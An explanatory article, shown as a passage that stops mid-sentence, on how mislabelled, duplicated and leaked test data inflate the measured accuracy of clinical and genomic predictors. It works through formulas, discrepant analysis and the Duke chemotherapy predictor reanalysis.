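# How mislabelled and non-independent test data inflate the measured accuracy of clinical predictors

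## How the accuracy of a clinical predictor is measured

A clinical predictor is a model that takes measurements from a patient and returns a diagnosis, a risk or a likely response to treatment. Some are short formulas, such as the Framingham score, which estimates the risk of heart disease from age, blood pressure and a few other facts. Others come from machine learning, in which a program works out the formula from the records of past patients. Researchers publish thousands of clinical predictors a year, according to *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting them.

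Doctors and journals trust a clinical predictor mainly because of its test score, which is how often it was right on patients whose outcomes were already known. An error in those patients' data can therefore make a useless or harmful predictor look good. Some of the clearest examples come from genomic medicine, which works from the molecules in a patient's cells.

### From a biopsy to a prediction

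Many genomic predictors use gene expression, the activity of genes in a tissue. A cell that uses a gene copies it into RNA, so the amount of each RNA in a sample indicates how active the matching gene was. Laboratories measure these amounts with a microarray, a chip covered in probes that each bind a particular RNA, or with RNA sequencing, which reads and counts RNA fragments. Either method gives thousands of measurements per sample. A signature is a set of such measurements, usually of genes, with a rule for combining them into a prediction.

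*Effect of training-sample size and classification difficulty* (Popovici, Chen and colleagues, 2010) uses a typical dataset of 230 breast cancers from a research programme at the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. Before any treatment, a doctor drew cells from each tumour through a fine needle. The laboratory put the cells in a preservative, froze them at −80°C, and later extracted the RNA and ran it on microarrays, in several batches over the years. *Discovering Pair-wise Synergies in Microarray Data*, which reused the same tumours, reports 22,283 readings per chip.

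The patients then had six months of chemotherapy, followed by surgery. A patient counted as a responder if no invasive cancer remained in the breast or lymph nodes. This recorded outcome is the label used to score predictions. The data form a table with 230 rows, 22,283 columns of readings and one column of labels, and the task is to find a rule that predicts the label from the readings.

### Training, cross-validation and testing

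The training set is the group of samples researchers use to build a model, which includes choosing all its genes, cut-offs and settings. Popovici and colleagues used the first 130 patients as their training set. They combined five ways of ranking the genes with eight kinds of algorithm to make 40 predictors of response, and allowed each predictor between 2 and 41 genes.

A model usually scores better on its own training set than on new patients because it has fitted chance patterns in that set along with the biology, which statisticians call overfitting. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, demonstrate this with a model of death after injury that used four real clinical measurements and ten columns of pure noise. They scored it by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With plenty of patients, the AUC was 0.815. When they built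 the model on small samples and scored it on those same samples, the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was on average much too high.

That model had 14 columns. With 22,283 columns, chance associations are far more likely. Even if no gene were related to response, testing each one at the 0.001 significance level would still flag about 22 genes on average.

Cross-validation gives a fairer estimate of accuracy from the training set. The researcher splits the 130 patients into five groups of 26, builds the model on four groups, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been the test group once. Popovici and colleagues ran this procedure ten times with different splits. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each group is a single patient. The researcher builds the model on all the other patients, predicts the outcome of the one left out, and repeats this for every patient.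 *Gene expression profile and response to trastuzumab–docetaxel-based treatment in breast carcinoma* used this method on 25 tumours with a 28-gene signature, which identified 6 of the 11 responders.

The estimate is fair only if researchers repeat every step of model-building from scratch in each round, including the choice of genes. *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences* (Cao, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) sets a strict rule that the model must not encounter the held-out data, or anything derived from them, during training. The 28 genes appear to have come from a comparison of all 25 tumours, so each patient had probably influenced the choice of genes before being left out. This is a case of data leakage, in which information about the test labels or test samples reaches the model by any route before its test. Popovici and colleagues guarded against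 it by running a second cross-validation inside each round, on that round's training patients only, to decide how many genes to use.

A test set is a group of samples that the researcher sets aside to measure the accuracy of a finished model. Popovici and colleagues used the next 100 patients, 15 of whom responded. Their 40 predictors reached AUCs between 0.61 and 0.80 on these patients, only slightly below the estimates from within the training set. The 0.80 should be interpreted with some caution because it is the best of 40 results on the same 100 patients. Choosing that predictor because of its result would make the test set part of the training set.

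Popovici and colleagues call their 100 patients a "validation set", as medical papers usually do. In machine learning, the term means samples used to tune a model's settings before the final test, so they are part of training. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020) read 201 papers that applied deep learning, a form of machine learning, to medical images (*Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*). "Validation" meant tuning in 118 of them, testing in 74 and both in 9. A reader who mistakes a tuning score for a test score will overestimate the model's accuracy. Collins and colleagues avoid the word in the TRIPOD+AI guideline and write "evaluation data" instead.

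External validation, a harder test, runs the finished model on patients from a different place or time than the ones used to build it. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, stress that the model must be tested exactly as its makers specified it, without refitting it to the new patients. This requires a locked-down predictor, whose genes, formula, code and cut-offs are all fixed before the test.

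A random split of one dataset does not count as an external test, even though no patient appears in both halves, because both halves come from the same source. The Houston test set is an intermediate case, because its patients came later than the training patients but through the same programme, and their samples were measured on the same type of chip. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that even one good external result does not settle how accurate a predictor is, because the next hospital may differ again.

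### A test on 100 patients

Suppose a predictor sorts the 100 Houston test patients into likely responders and likely non-responders. The totals of 15 and 85 are real, but the predictor's results are invented for the example.

| | Responded | Did not respond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to respond | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Predicted not to respond | 6 | 68 | 74 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of true responders that the predictor finds, here 9 of 15, or 60%. Specificity is the share of non-responders that it rules out, here 68 of 85, or 80%. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, here 9 plus 68 out of 100, or 77%.

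Accuracy can mislead when one group is much larger than the other. A rule that predicts "will not respond" for everybody would be right for 85 of these patients, and so be more accurate than the predictor, without identifying any responders.

The AUC (short for "area under the curve") avoids that trap. It is the chance that the model scores a random responder above a random non-responder. There are 15 × 85 = 1,275 ways to pair one of each:

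- In 9 × 68 = 612 pairs the predictor puts the responder higher.
- In 6 × 17 = 102 pairs it puts the non-responder higher.
- In the other 561 pairs both patients get the same verdict, and each of these ties counts as half.

The AUC is therefore (612 + 280.5) / 1,275 = 0.70. The rule that predicts "no" for every patient produces a tie on every pair, so its AUC is 0.5. Most real predictors give each patient a graded score and so produce few ties, but the counting is the same.

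All of these figures come from one group of 100 patients, and a different 100 would have given different figures. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95 times in 100. For 77 right out of 100, a standard method gives 68% to 84%. The sensitivity is based on only 15 patients, so its interval is wider, from 36% to 80%. The interval for the AUC is roughly 0.57 to 0.83, from barely better than guessing to quite good. Large test sets give much narrower intervals. Riley and colleagues used 38,642 patients to test a model that predicts death after a heart attack, and got an AUC of 0.81, with an interval of 0.80 to 0.82.

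### What a test score takes for granted

A confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for errors in the data. Treating the 77% as an estimate of true accuracy (the share of correct predictions on new patients of the same kind) assumes that the labels are right and that the test samples are independent of the training samples and of each other.

A label can be wrong because someone misjudged the outcome or because someone recorded it incorrectly. To check the judgement, Riley and colleagues recommend asking, among other things, whether the outcome was defined the same way for all patients and whether the people who determined it did so without knowing the predictor's inputs. Even if the judgement is right, a clerical error can make the label wrong. For example, a pathologist may read the tissue correctly, but someone may enter the diagnosis beside another patient's data. A correct prediction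 may then be counted as wrong, or a wrong one as correct. Such errors often lower the measured accuracy, but they can also raise it, depending on which patients they affect.

Independence from the training set matters because a model can correctly classify a sample it was trained on without having learned anything general. If the same tumour appears in both sets under different names, the model only needs to match it to its copy. Independence within the test set affects how precisely the test measures accuracy. Suppose the 100 samples came from 50 patients, two samples each, and the predictor was either right on both of a patient's samples or wrong on both. The test would then provide only 50 patients' worth of evidence, and the interval around 77% would widen to about 64% to 86%. Using patients from one hospital can cause a milder form of the same problem, because they tend to have similar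 characteristics and receive similar care.

The score cannot show whether either assumption holds. The example predictor already misses on 23 patients, and a disagreement caused by a wrong label would look like any other miss. Comparing test results with cross-validation is only a limited check. Popovici and colleagues took the close agreement between the two as a sign that there was no strong batch effect, which is a difference between measurements caused by date, machine, site or processing rather than biology. That is a fair inference about differences between the training and test sets, but an error in both would leave the agreement intact.

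Provenance, the documented history of a dataset, can support the assumptions. It records who collected the data, from whom, when and how, and what has changed since. A sceptic can use it to trace a label back to the pathology report, or to find out whether two sample names belong to one patient. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* (Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues, 2025) presents provenance chiefly as a safeguard against fraud, since invented data are harder to slip in when every step has a record. Provenance guards against honest mistakes in the same way, since they too leave a dataset looking orderly.

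### Why genomic predictors are exposed

All clinical predictors depend on these assumptions, but a doctor has some chance of noticing when a simple predictor goes wrong. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, published *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) after gene-expression predictors were used prematurely in cancer trials at Duke University. The report contrasts such predictors with tests of a single molecule. HER2, a protein that some breast cancers make in excess, has a known role in the disease, so a doctor can ask whether a HER2 result fits the rest of the case. A 50-gene signature often has no clear biological rationale. If somebody mixed up two columns of its data, it would still return a plausible number, and no clinician could tell by eye that it was wrong.

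Even an unexpected list of genes does not alert researchers to a problem as it should, because several quite different lists can be equally good. Popovici and colleagues compared the genes that their five ranking methods picked for the same question, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. For response to chemotherapy, the agreement was 0.54, although the resulting predictors performed about equally well.

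Many people also handle the data. In the Houston case, samples were taken by needle, frozen and run on a chip. Scaling software then turned the chip's raw file into a table of readings, which somebody had to join to a separate record of each patient's outcome. The programme passed the data on without individual patient identifiers. This is right for privacy, but it means that an outside analyst who doubts a label cannot trace it back to the patient. Finally, the data went into a public archive, from which other groups download them and begin their own analyses.

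Label counts can differ slightly between papers that use the same test set. Popovici and colleagues count 60 tumours as positive for the oestrogen receptor, a protein that doctors routinely test for in breast cancer, and 40 as negative. *Discovering Pair-wise Synergies in Microarray Data* gives 61 and 39 for what should be the same 100 patients. The difference may come from a correction, a typing error or a different cut-off. One changed label in 100 has little effect on measured accuracy, but only a record of who changed it and why could show which count is right.

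## When errors in test data raise measured accuracy, and when they lower it

When a predictor has two possible answers, a wrong test label makes a correct prediction count as an error, or an incorrect prediction count as correct.

To add this up over a test set, let *a* be the predictor's true accuracy. Let *r* be the share of wrong labels among the patients it gets right, and *w* the share among the patients it gets wrong. Then:

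measured accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

The first term counts correct predictions with correct labels, and the second counts wrong predictions that match wrong labels. Suppose a predictor is right about 60 of 100 patients, and all 60 have correct labels (r = 0), but 16 of the other 40 have wrong labels (w = 0.40). The predictor scores 60 + 16 = 76, so its measured accuracy is 0.76 although its true accuracy is 0.60.

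The score rises only if *w*/*r* exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the predictor's true accuracy. That threshold is 1.5 when *a* is 0.60, 4 when it is 0.80 and 19 when it is 0.95, so wrong labels inflate the scores of weak predictors much more easily than those of strong ones.

The same relation has a form that is easier to use in an audit. Let *e* be the share of all labels that are wrong, and *b* the predictor's true accuracy on the patients who have those wrong labels:

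measured accuracy = a + e(1 − 2b)

Wrong labels raise the score exactly when the predictor was wrong about more than half of the mislabelled patients. An auditor who has corrected a batch of labels can count how many of those patients the predictor got wrong. In the example, e is 0.16 and b is 0.

Label errors are prediction-dependent when *r* and *w* differ, meaning that labels are wrong more often for correct predictions than for incorrect ones, or the reverse.

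### Random errors

If the label errors are independent of the predictions, *r* and *w* both equal *e*, and the formula becomes a + e(1 − 2a). With a true accuracy of 0.80 and 10% wrong labels, 8 correct predictions in every 100 cases count as wrong and 2 wrong predictions count as correct, so the measured accuracy is 0.74.

| True accuracy | Measured, 5% wrong labels | Measured, 10% wrong | Measured, 20% wrong |
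|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Random errors pull every score towards 0.50, so they raise scores that start below it. The 5% column is a reasonable guide to ordinary data, because roughly 5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong. That figure comes from *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026), which cites a 2021 study by Northcutt and colleagues.

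Anyone who knows *e* can correct the measured accuracy with the formula a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e). For the predictor that scored 0.74, this gives 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.80. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two methods that make a similar correction to sensitivity and specificity. Both methods need the error rates of the labels.

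Random labelling errors lower measured sensitivity more when responders are rare. Take 1,000 patients with the same mix as the Houston test set, 150 responders and 850 non-responders, and the invented predictor with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%. Suppose a clerk mislabels a random 10% of each group. The records now show 220 responders, 135 real and 85 mislabelled. The predictor flags 81 of the real responders and 17 of the mislabelled ones, so its measured sensitivity is 98 out of 220, or 45%. Its measured specificity falls only from 80% to 79%, because only 15 of the 780 recorded non-responders are actually responders.

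### The effect on AUC

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, derived the corresponding formula for AUC:

measured AUC = (1 − α − β) × true AUC + (α + β)/2

Here α is the share of recorded responders who did not really respond, and β is the share of recorded non-responders who did. The formula follows from the definition of AUC, which compares a random recorded responder with a random recorded non-responder:

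- In a share (1 − α)(1 − β) of pairs both labels are right, and the model puts the recorded responder higher with a probability equal to the true AUC.
- In a share αβ both labels are wrong, so that probability is 1 − AUC.
- In all other pairs the two patients really belong to the same group, and the probability is one half.

Adding up the three contributions gives the formula.

The formula holds only if the errors are random within each group, so that the mislabelled non-responders, for example, are a fair sample of all non-responders. α and β are the shares of recorded responders and recorded non-responders whose labels are wrong, and they are easily confused with the rates at which labels flip. In the example of 1,000 patients, the clerk flipped 10% of each group, but α is 85/220, or 0.39, and β is 15/780, or 0.02. The measured AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.62. Using 0.10 for both would give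 0.66, which is correct only when the two groups are equally large. To calculate α, Menon and colleagues multiply the share of patients who are true non-responders by their flip rate, then divide by the share recorded as responders.

Menon and colleagues also assume that α + β is less than 1. At 1, the labels carry no information and every model has a measured AUC of 0.5. Above 1, the labels are reversed on balance, so a model with a higher true AUC has a lower measured AUC. Swapping every label makes α and β both 1, and the formula reduces to 1 − AUC because every pair is reversed.

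If the responder and non-responder labels in the test data are swapped, a good model with an AUC of 0.80 scores 0.20, which would probably make its builders suspicious. The swap is more dangerous when a model with a true AUC of 0.20, which usually ranks non-responders above responders, scores 0.80, because doctors who trusted it would tend to give the drug to the patients it does not help. Reanalysts of the Duke chemotherapy predictors reported reversed labels of this kind.

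Random errors within each group narrow the gaps between models' AUCs but don't change their ranking, because the formula shrinks every model's score by the same factor. Menon and colleagues prove the same for balanced error, the average of the error rates in the two groups.

Mislabelled test data can reverse the ranking of two models by plain accuracy. Suppose half the patients respond, model A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%, and model B has 50% and 95%. Their true accuracies are 75% and 72.5%. If the records list a random 40% of responders as non-responders, A's measured accuracy drops to 59% while B's stays at 72.5%.

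Errors that depend on the individual patient are harder to analyse. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that under a broad range of such errors, patients who are more likely to be truly positive are still more likely to have a positive label. A model trained to maximise AUC on noisy labels can therefore still rank patients correctly. However, this result does not provide a simple correction for a test score.

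### Imperfect reference standards

In medicine, the label often comes from another test, such as a laboratory culture or a specialist's reading of a scan. Statisticians call this the reference standard and have studied the effects of its errors for more than half a century. The effect of these errors on measured accuracy depends largely on whether the reference and the new test err independently, given the patient's true condition.

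Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, worked out the algebra. If the errors are independent, the measured sensitivity falls short of the true one by this amount:

(1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity of the reference) × J / (share of patients the reference calls positive)

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. J is the new test's sensitivity plus its specificity, minus 1, and is above zero for any useful test. No factor can be negative, so the measured sensitivity is never too high, and it is exact only if the reference never gives a false positive. A matching formula shows that the measured specificity is never too high either.

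If the errors are not independent, Subtil and colleagues add a second term that depends on the covariance of the two tests among patients with the condition and among those without. The covariance measures how much more often the tests agree than they would if they were independent. The second term can be positive or negative, and a large positive one can outweigh the shortfall.

One of their settings, based on tests for infections such as chlamydia and tuberculosis, shows how much is at stake. The new test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The reference has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, and 10% of patients have the infection. Working the formulas through for 2,000 patients gives these results:

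| | True value | Measured, errors independent | Measured, errors overlap as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 55.7% | 100% |
| Specificity | 90% | 86.4% | 91.6% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 83.2% | 92.5% |

The new test and the reference have the same error rates in both measured columns. The only difference is which patients they get wrong.

Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) showed in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* that overlapping errors can make a test look worse than it is, although some statisticians had assumed they always make it look better. In their example, both tests have a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and their errors overlap moderately. The measured sensitivity is too low when the condition is rare and too high when it is common, and the reverse holds for specificity.

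When the overlap in errors is halfway between independence and the maximum, the formulas give a measured sensitivity of 69% at a prevalence of 10% and 89% at a prevalence of 90%. Measured accuracy is 84% at both prevalences, compared with a true accuracy of 80%. If the errors were independent, measured accuracy would be 68%.

A common reason for label errors and prediction errors to overlap is that some patients are harder to classify than others. This alone does not inflate measured accuracy. Suppose that 120 of 200 patients are clear cases with correct labels, and the predictor classifies 114 of them correctly. The other 80 are borderline. The predictor classifies 48 of these correctly, and a random quarter of their labels are wrong. The wrong labels make 12 correct predictions look wrong and 8 wrong predictions look correct, so measured accuracy is 79%, while true accuracy is 81%. Wrong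 labels are nearly three times as common among the predictor's errors as among its correct predictions, but at this true accuracy the ratio would have to exceed about 4.3 to inflate measured accuracy.

Mislabelling raises measured accuracy only when the predictor does worse than a coin flip on some group of mislabelled patients. This can happen when the same feature of a patient misleads both the predictor and whoever assigned the label. According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, the classifier and the reference often cannot be assumed independent when both rely on the same phenomenon or process.

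### Correcting labels only where the model disagreed

A research team may recheck the labels of only those patients its predictor appeared to get wrong. Even if every correction is right, the new score will still be biased, because the check fixes the wrong labels that counted against the predictor and leaves those that counted in its favour. In the formula, *r* falls to zero and *w* stays the same, so measured accuracy = a + (1 − a)w, which is never lower than the true accuracy.

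Evaluators of laboratory tests call the practice discrepant resolution or discrepant analysis. The US Food and Drug Administration gives a worked example in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). A new test and an older, imperfect one give the same answer for 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. The evaluators run a definitive test on the other nine and find that the new test was right about eight. They correct those eight labels and report agreement of 219 out of 220, or 99.5%.

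Running the definitive test on everyone would have shown that the new test was right about 212 people, or 96.4%. Both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 people on whom they agreed, and nobody rechecked those. The FDA points out that even a coin flip in place of the definitive test would raise the agreement. With nine disagreements, the agreement would rise to about 98% on average.

The FDA holds that a valid estimate requires giving the definitive test to at least some of the people on whom the two tests agree. Here, a random third of the 211 would contain two or three of the seven shared errors on average, and tripling the number found would give a fair estimate of the total.

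*Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* found that the bias usually favours the new test, and that its size depends on the accuracy of all the tests involved and on how many specimens are abnormal. Hadgu (1999) also objects on principle that the new test should have no part in deciding the patient's true condition.

Discrepant analysis can still come closer to the truth than leaving the labels unchanged. Subtil and colleagues included it despite the criticism, and found that it gave the best results in most of the cases they examined where errors were independent. In the setting shown in the table, the true sensitivity is 90%. The original labels give a measured sensitivity of 56%, and rechecking the disagreements with a second imperfect test gives 94%.

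Rechecking only the cases where the predictor and the label disagree leaves a bias of (1 − a)w, where a is the predictor's true accuracy and w is the share of its errors where the label is also wrong. This bias is small when the predictor is good and its errors are independent of the label errors. For a predictor with a true accuracy of 0.80 and 10% random label errors, rechecking raises measured accuracy from 0.74 to 0.82. The bias is much larger for a weak predictor that shares its errors with the labels. With a = 0.60 and w = 0.40, measured accuracy after rechecking is 0.76.

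Some evaluators still recalculate accuracy after investigating discrepant results. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* (2026) investigated 62 discrepancies and reported that positive agreement "improved to 95.3%", although 34 of them remained unresolved. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) also investigated its discrepancies, but published the findings separately and did not recalculate the scores. This is better practice because readers can see the errors in the reference without getting a biased score.

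### Dropping awkward samples

Removing patients from the test set can raise the score even if every remaining label is correct. Suppose a team drops a share *s* of the patients the predictor gets right and a share *t* of those it gets wrong. Then:

measured accuracy = a(1 − s) / [a(1 − s) + (1 − a)(1 − t)]

The result is too high whenever *t* is even slightly larger than *s*. This condition is much easier to meet than the one for wrong labels, where the ratio has to pass a threshold.

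In the example of 200 patients, a team might reasonably decide that the 80 borderline cases have unreliable labels and leave them out. The predictor is right about 114 of the remaining 120, so its measured accuracy rises from 81% to 95%. The 95% is correct for clear cases but misleading for the patients a clinic would see, since 40% of them would be borderline.

The same thing happens when evaluators discard unclear test results. The FDA advises against this and suggests, as one option, reporting the scores twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative. Excluding samples is easier to defend if the team sets the rule before anyone sees a prediction and describes the narrower group the score applies to. Even a neutral rule, such as a minimum sample quality, can remove patients who are hard to classify more often than those who are easy.

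### Mistakes that the model learns

When the training and test labels contain the same systematic mistake, a model can learn the mistake and then score well for repeating it. Suppose a hospital's records mislabel every patient in a recognisable subgroup that makes up 20% of the total. A model trained on these records matches the recorded label for 80% of patients both inside and outside the subgroup, so its measured accuracy is 0.80. In the subgroup, however, every match is an error, so the model's true accuracy is 0.20 there and 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.68 overall.

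In the extreme case, all the labels are swapped in both the training and test sets. The model learns the reversed rule and is scored against reversed labels, so its true accuracy is 0.20 but its measured accuracy is 0.80. A random split of the data cannot reveal either problem, and an external test set reveals it only if its labels come from a different process.

Dental imaging is an unusually well-documented example. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the labels came from experts who read the same images as the system, and in one more the source of the labels was unclear. Ordinary dental X-rays miss much of this disease. In one series of human cadavers, readers of a single digital X-ray found only 27% of the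 lesions that tissue sections confirmed.

A system that reproduced such readings faithfully would appear highly accurate. Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate that if a system's output depended on the disease only through what the readers had seen, a reported sensitivity of 90% against these labels would correspond to about 26% against the disease. They present this as a scenario because a real system might detect some of the lesions that readers miss.

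Researchers have tested one family of commercial systems against two kinds of label. Its sensitivity was 92.3% when the labels came from two readers of the same X-rays, and 47.9% when they came from three-dimensional scans that two specialists had read without seeing the system's results. The two studies also differed in size and patients, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

Alkhattab and Bokhary distinguish this problem from incorporation bias, in which the model's output helps determine the label. Keeping the readers unaware of the model's output prevents incorporation bias, but the readers and the model will still both miss a lesion that is invisible in the image. Detecting that error requires a label based on information the model did not use.

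Incorporation bias does occur. A 2025 commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a study of AI software for animal X-rays, objects that the study's "ground truth" was the median opinion of a small group of radiologists and the software itself. Databases of harmful gene variants can have a similar flaw when earlier predictors influenced their labels.

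Labels can also repeat doctors' systematic errors. If doctors have tended to miss a disease in some group of patients, a model trained on their diagnoses may miss it in that group too and be scored as correct, because the test labels contain the same error. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of how to assess clinical AI, describes models that look accurate because they reproduce historical bias.

### Does label noise make reported accuracy conservative?

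A predictor's true sensitivity and specificity are at least as high as the measured values under two conditions set out by Subtil and colleagues: the predictor is useful, and its errors are independent of the errors in the labels. In practice, independence means that the labels came from information the model never used, the people who assigned them did not know the predictions, and nobody revised the labels or the list of patients after seeing the results. Researchers rely on these conditions when they answer doubts about their labels by arguing that the real accuracy must be at least as high as the reported one.

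Tests for campylobacter, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, come close to this case. The traditional reference is to grow the bacterium in culture, which misses some infections but rarely gives a false positive. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* reports that using culture as the reference underestimated the sensitivity and specificity of all the newer tests. It analysed samples from 623 patients with a latent class model, which treats each patient's true infection status as unknown and estimates it from the pattern of results across several tests. Under this model, two of the newer tests had sensitivities of 98.5% and 97.2%.

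Even label errors made independently of the predictor can raise its measured accuracy, if they fall mostly on patients it got wrong. Suppose half the patients respond, and the predictor has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 95%, so its true accuracy is 62.5%. If the records list a random 40% of responders as non-responders, its measured accuracy rises to 70.5%, because it had also classed most of those patients as non-responders. On average, independent errors cannot raise measured accuracy if sensitivity and specificity are both above 50%.

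Even when all these conditions hold, the score underestimates true accuracy only on average. Suppose five labels in a test set of 100 are wrong at random. These errors raise a predictor's score if it was wrong about at least three of those five patients. The chance of this is 6% if its true accuracy is 0.80 and 32% if it is 0.60. The gain is at most five points, but it is more likely for less accurate predictors. If a predictor is worse than guessing, random errors raise its score on average too, so a harmful predictor can appear to do no worse than guessing.

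The amount of dependence in real data is less certain. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) used simulated data in which another patient characteristic affected two tests at once. Ignoring the resulting dependence in a latent class model generally caused little bias, even when the effect was moderate. Torrance-Rynard and Walter (1997), in *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance*, also found mostly small biases, but more serious ones when disease was rare and tests had low specificity, as in population screening.

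Given these results, it is unreasonable to assume that every noisy test set inflates the score. The results are less informative about a model trained on the same kind of labels it is tested on, where the dependence could be much stronger than between two laboratory tests. Statistical modelling may not resolve the question either. Subtil and colleagues cite work by Albert and Dodd showing that latent class models with different assumptions about dependence can fit the same data equally well and give different accuracies. A researcher who claims that the errors are harmless needs some evidence about which patients have the wrong labels, for example from relabelling a random sample with a better method.

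### Test samples that were also in the training set

Even with perfect labels, the score is too high if the model has already met some of the test samples. Let *d* be the share of test samples that also appear in the training set, and *m* the model's accuracy on them. Then:

measured accuracy = dm + (1 − d)a

If 20% of the test samples are duplicates of training samples, and a model gets all of those right but has a true accuracy of 0.60, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.68. In general, the inflation is *d*(*m* − *a*), where *d* is the fraction of test samples that are duplicates, *m* is the model's accuracy on them, and *a* is its true accuracy. A short formula with two or three measurements can hardly memorise individual patients, so *m* will be close to *a*. A flexible model that uses thousands of genes may memorise every training sample, in which case *m* will be close to 1. As with wrong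 labels, for a given *d* and *m*, the inflation is larger for models with lower true accuracy.

A researcher who can identify the duplicates should remove them and score the model on the rest. If only the measured accuracy and estimates of *d* and *m* are available, the formula gives *a* = (measured accuracy − *dm*) / (1 − *d*). In the example, this is (0.68 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.60.

Duplicates can also hide wrong labels. If a sample has the same wrong label in the training and test sets, a model that recalls the label gives the wrong answer but is counted as correct. With 10% of all labels wrong at random, the predictor with a true accuracy of 0.60 scores 0.58 on new samples but still 1.00 on the duplicates, for a total of 0.66. If the two copies have different labels, the recalled answer is counted as wrong, and enough such pairs could push the score below the true accuracy.

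### Duplicates within the test set

Copies of the same specimen in the test set do not necessarily raise or lower measured accuracy, but they make the estimate look more precise than it is.

To see by how much, give each patient a 1 if the predictor is right and a 0 if it is wrong, and assume that it treats all copies of a patient alike. The measured accuracy is the average of these numbers, weighted by each patient's number of copies. Its variance, the usual measure of how much a result would differ from one group of patients to another, is a(1 − a) × (sum of squared copies) / (sum of copies)². A test on *n* different patients has a variance of a(1 − a)/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of different patients that would have provided the same precision:

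effective sample size = (sum of copies)² / (sum of squared copies)

For 50 patients with two samples each, the effective sample size is 100² / (50 × 4) = 50. Uneven copying reduces it further. If 40 patients appear once and 10 appear six times, there are still 100 samples from 50 patients, but the effective sample size is 100² / (40 + 360) = 25. A measured accuracy of 77% then has a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 89%, instead of the 68% to 84% that a researcher would calculate by treating the samples as 100 patients.

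Duplicated test samples can make a result that might be due to chance look solid. A predictor that is right about 31 of 50 patients has an accuracy of 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 74%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. If every sample appears twice, the predictor is right about 62 of 100, and an interval calculated as if all 100 were independent is 52% to 71%, which excludes 50%.

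The formula assumes that copies are always right or wrong together. But two needle samples from one tumour might fall on opposite sides of a cut-off, and the second then adds some information. If the results within each pair have a correlation of 0.5, 100 samples made up of such pairs have an effective sample size of 100/1.5, or about 67.

Average accuracy shifts if the predictor does unusually well or badly on the patients with many samples. Suppose it is right about 9 of the 10 patients who appear six times and 28 of the 40 who appear once. Counting samples, it is right on 54 + 28 = 82 out of 100, or 82%, but counting patients, it is right on 37 out of 50, or 74%. The FDA's formulas for sensitivity and specificity assume that no patient contributes more than one sample, and the agency asks anyone whose data don't meet this assumption to consult its statisticians. For a published test set,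 the simplest remedy is to keep one sample per patient, chosen without looking at the predictions. This is possible only if the records show which samples belong to the same person.

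## The Duke chemotherapy predictors: what reanalysis found in the data

Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, biostatisticians at the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center, examined a group of clinical predictors built at Duke University after colleagues who hoped to use them asked the two to check the method. The test files did not show which samples came from the same patient, so Baggerly and Coombes had to infer this from the readings. They found duplicated samples, wrong labels, misnamed genes and one drug's results printed under the name of another. By then Duke was running clinical trials in which the predictors helped to choose patients' chemotherapy.

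The predictors came from Anil Potti, a cancer researcher, and his mentor Joseph Nevins. Potti, Dressman and colleagues (2006) reported in *Genomic signatures to guide the use of chemotherapeutics* that gene activity in laboratory-grown cancer cells could predict which patients a drug would help. They presented signatures for seven drugs and combined them to predict the response to several drugs at once. The idea attracted a lot of attention, partly because the drug data behind it are public for every chemotherapy drug in use, so if the method worked, anyone could build a predictor for any of them.

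### From cell lines to patients

A cell line is a population of cells from one patient's tissue that laboratories have grown and copied for years. The US National Cancer Institute tests drugs on a standard panel, the NCI-60, which covers nine types of human tumour. A technician puts portions of a cell line into six wells, treats five of them with doses that are each a tenth of the one before, and leaves the sixth untreated. Comparing growth in the treated and untreated wells gives three summary doses: the GI50, which halves growth; the TGI, which stops it; and the LC50, which kills half the cells.

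Potti and Nevins's recipe had four steps:

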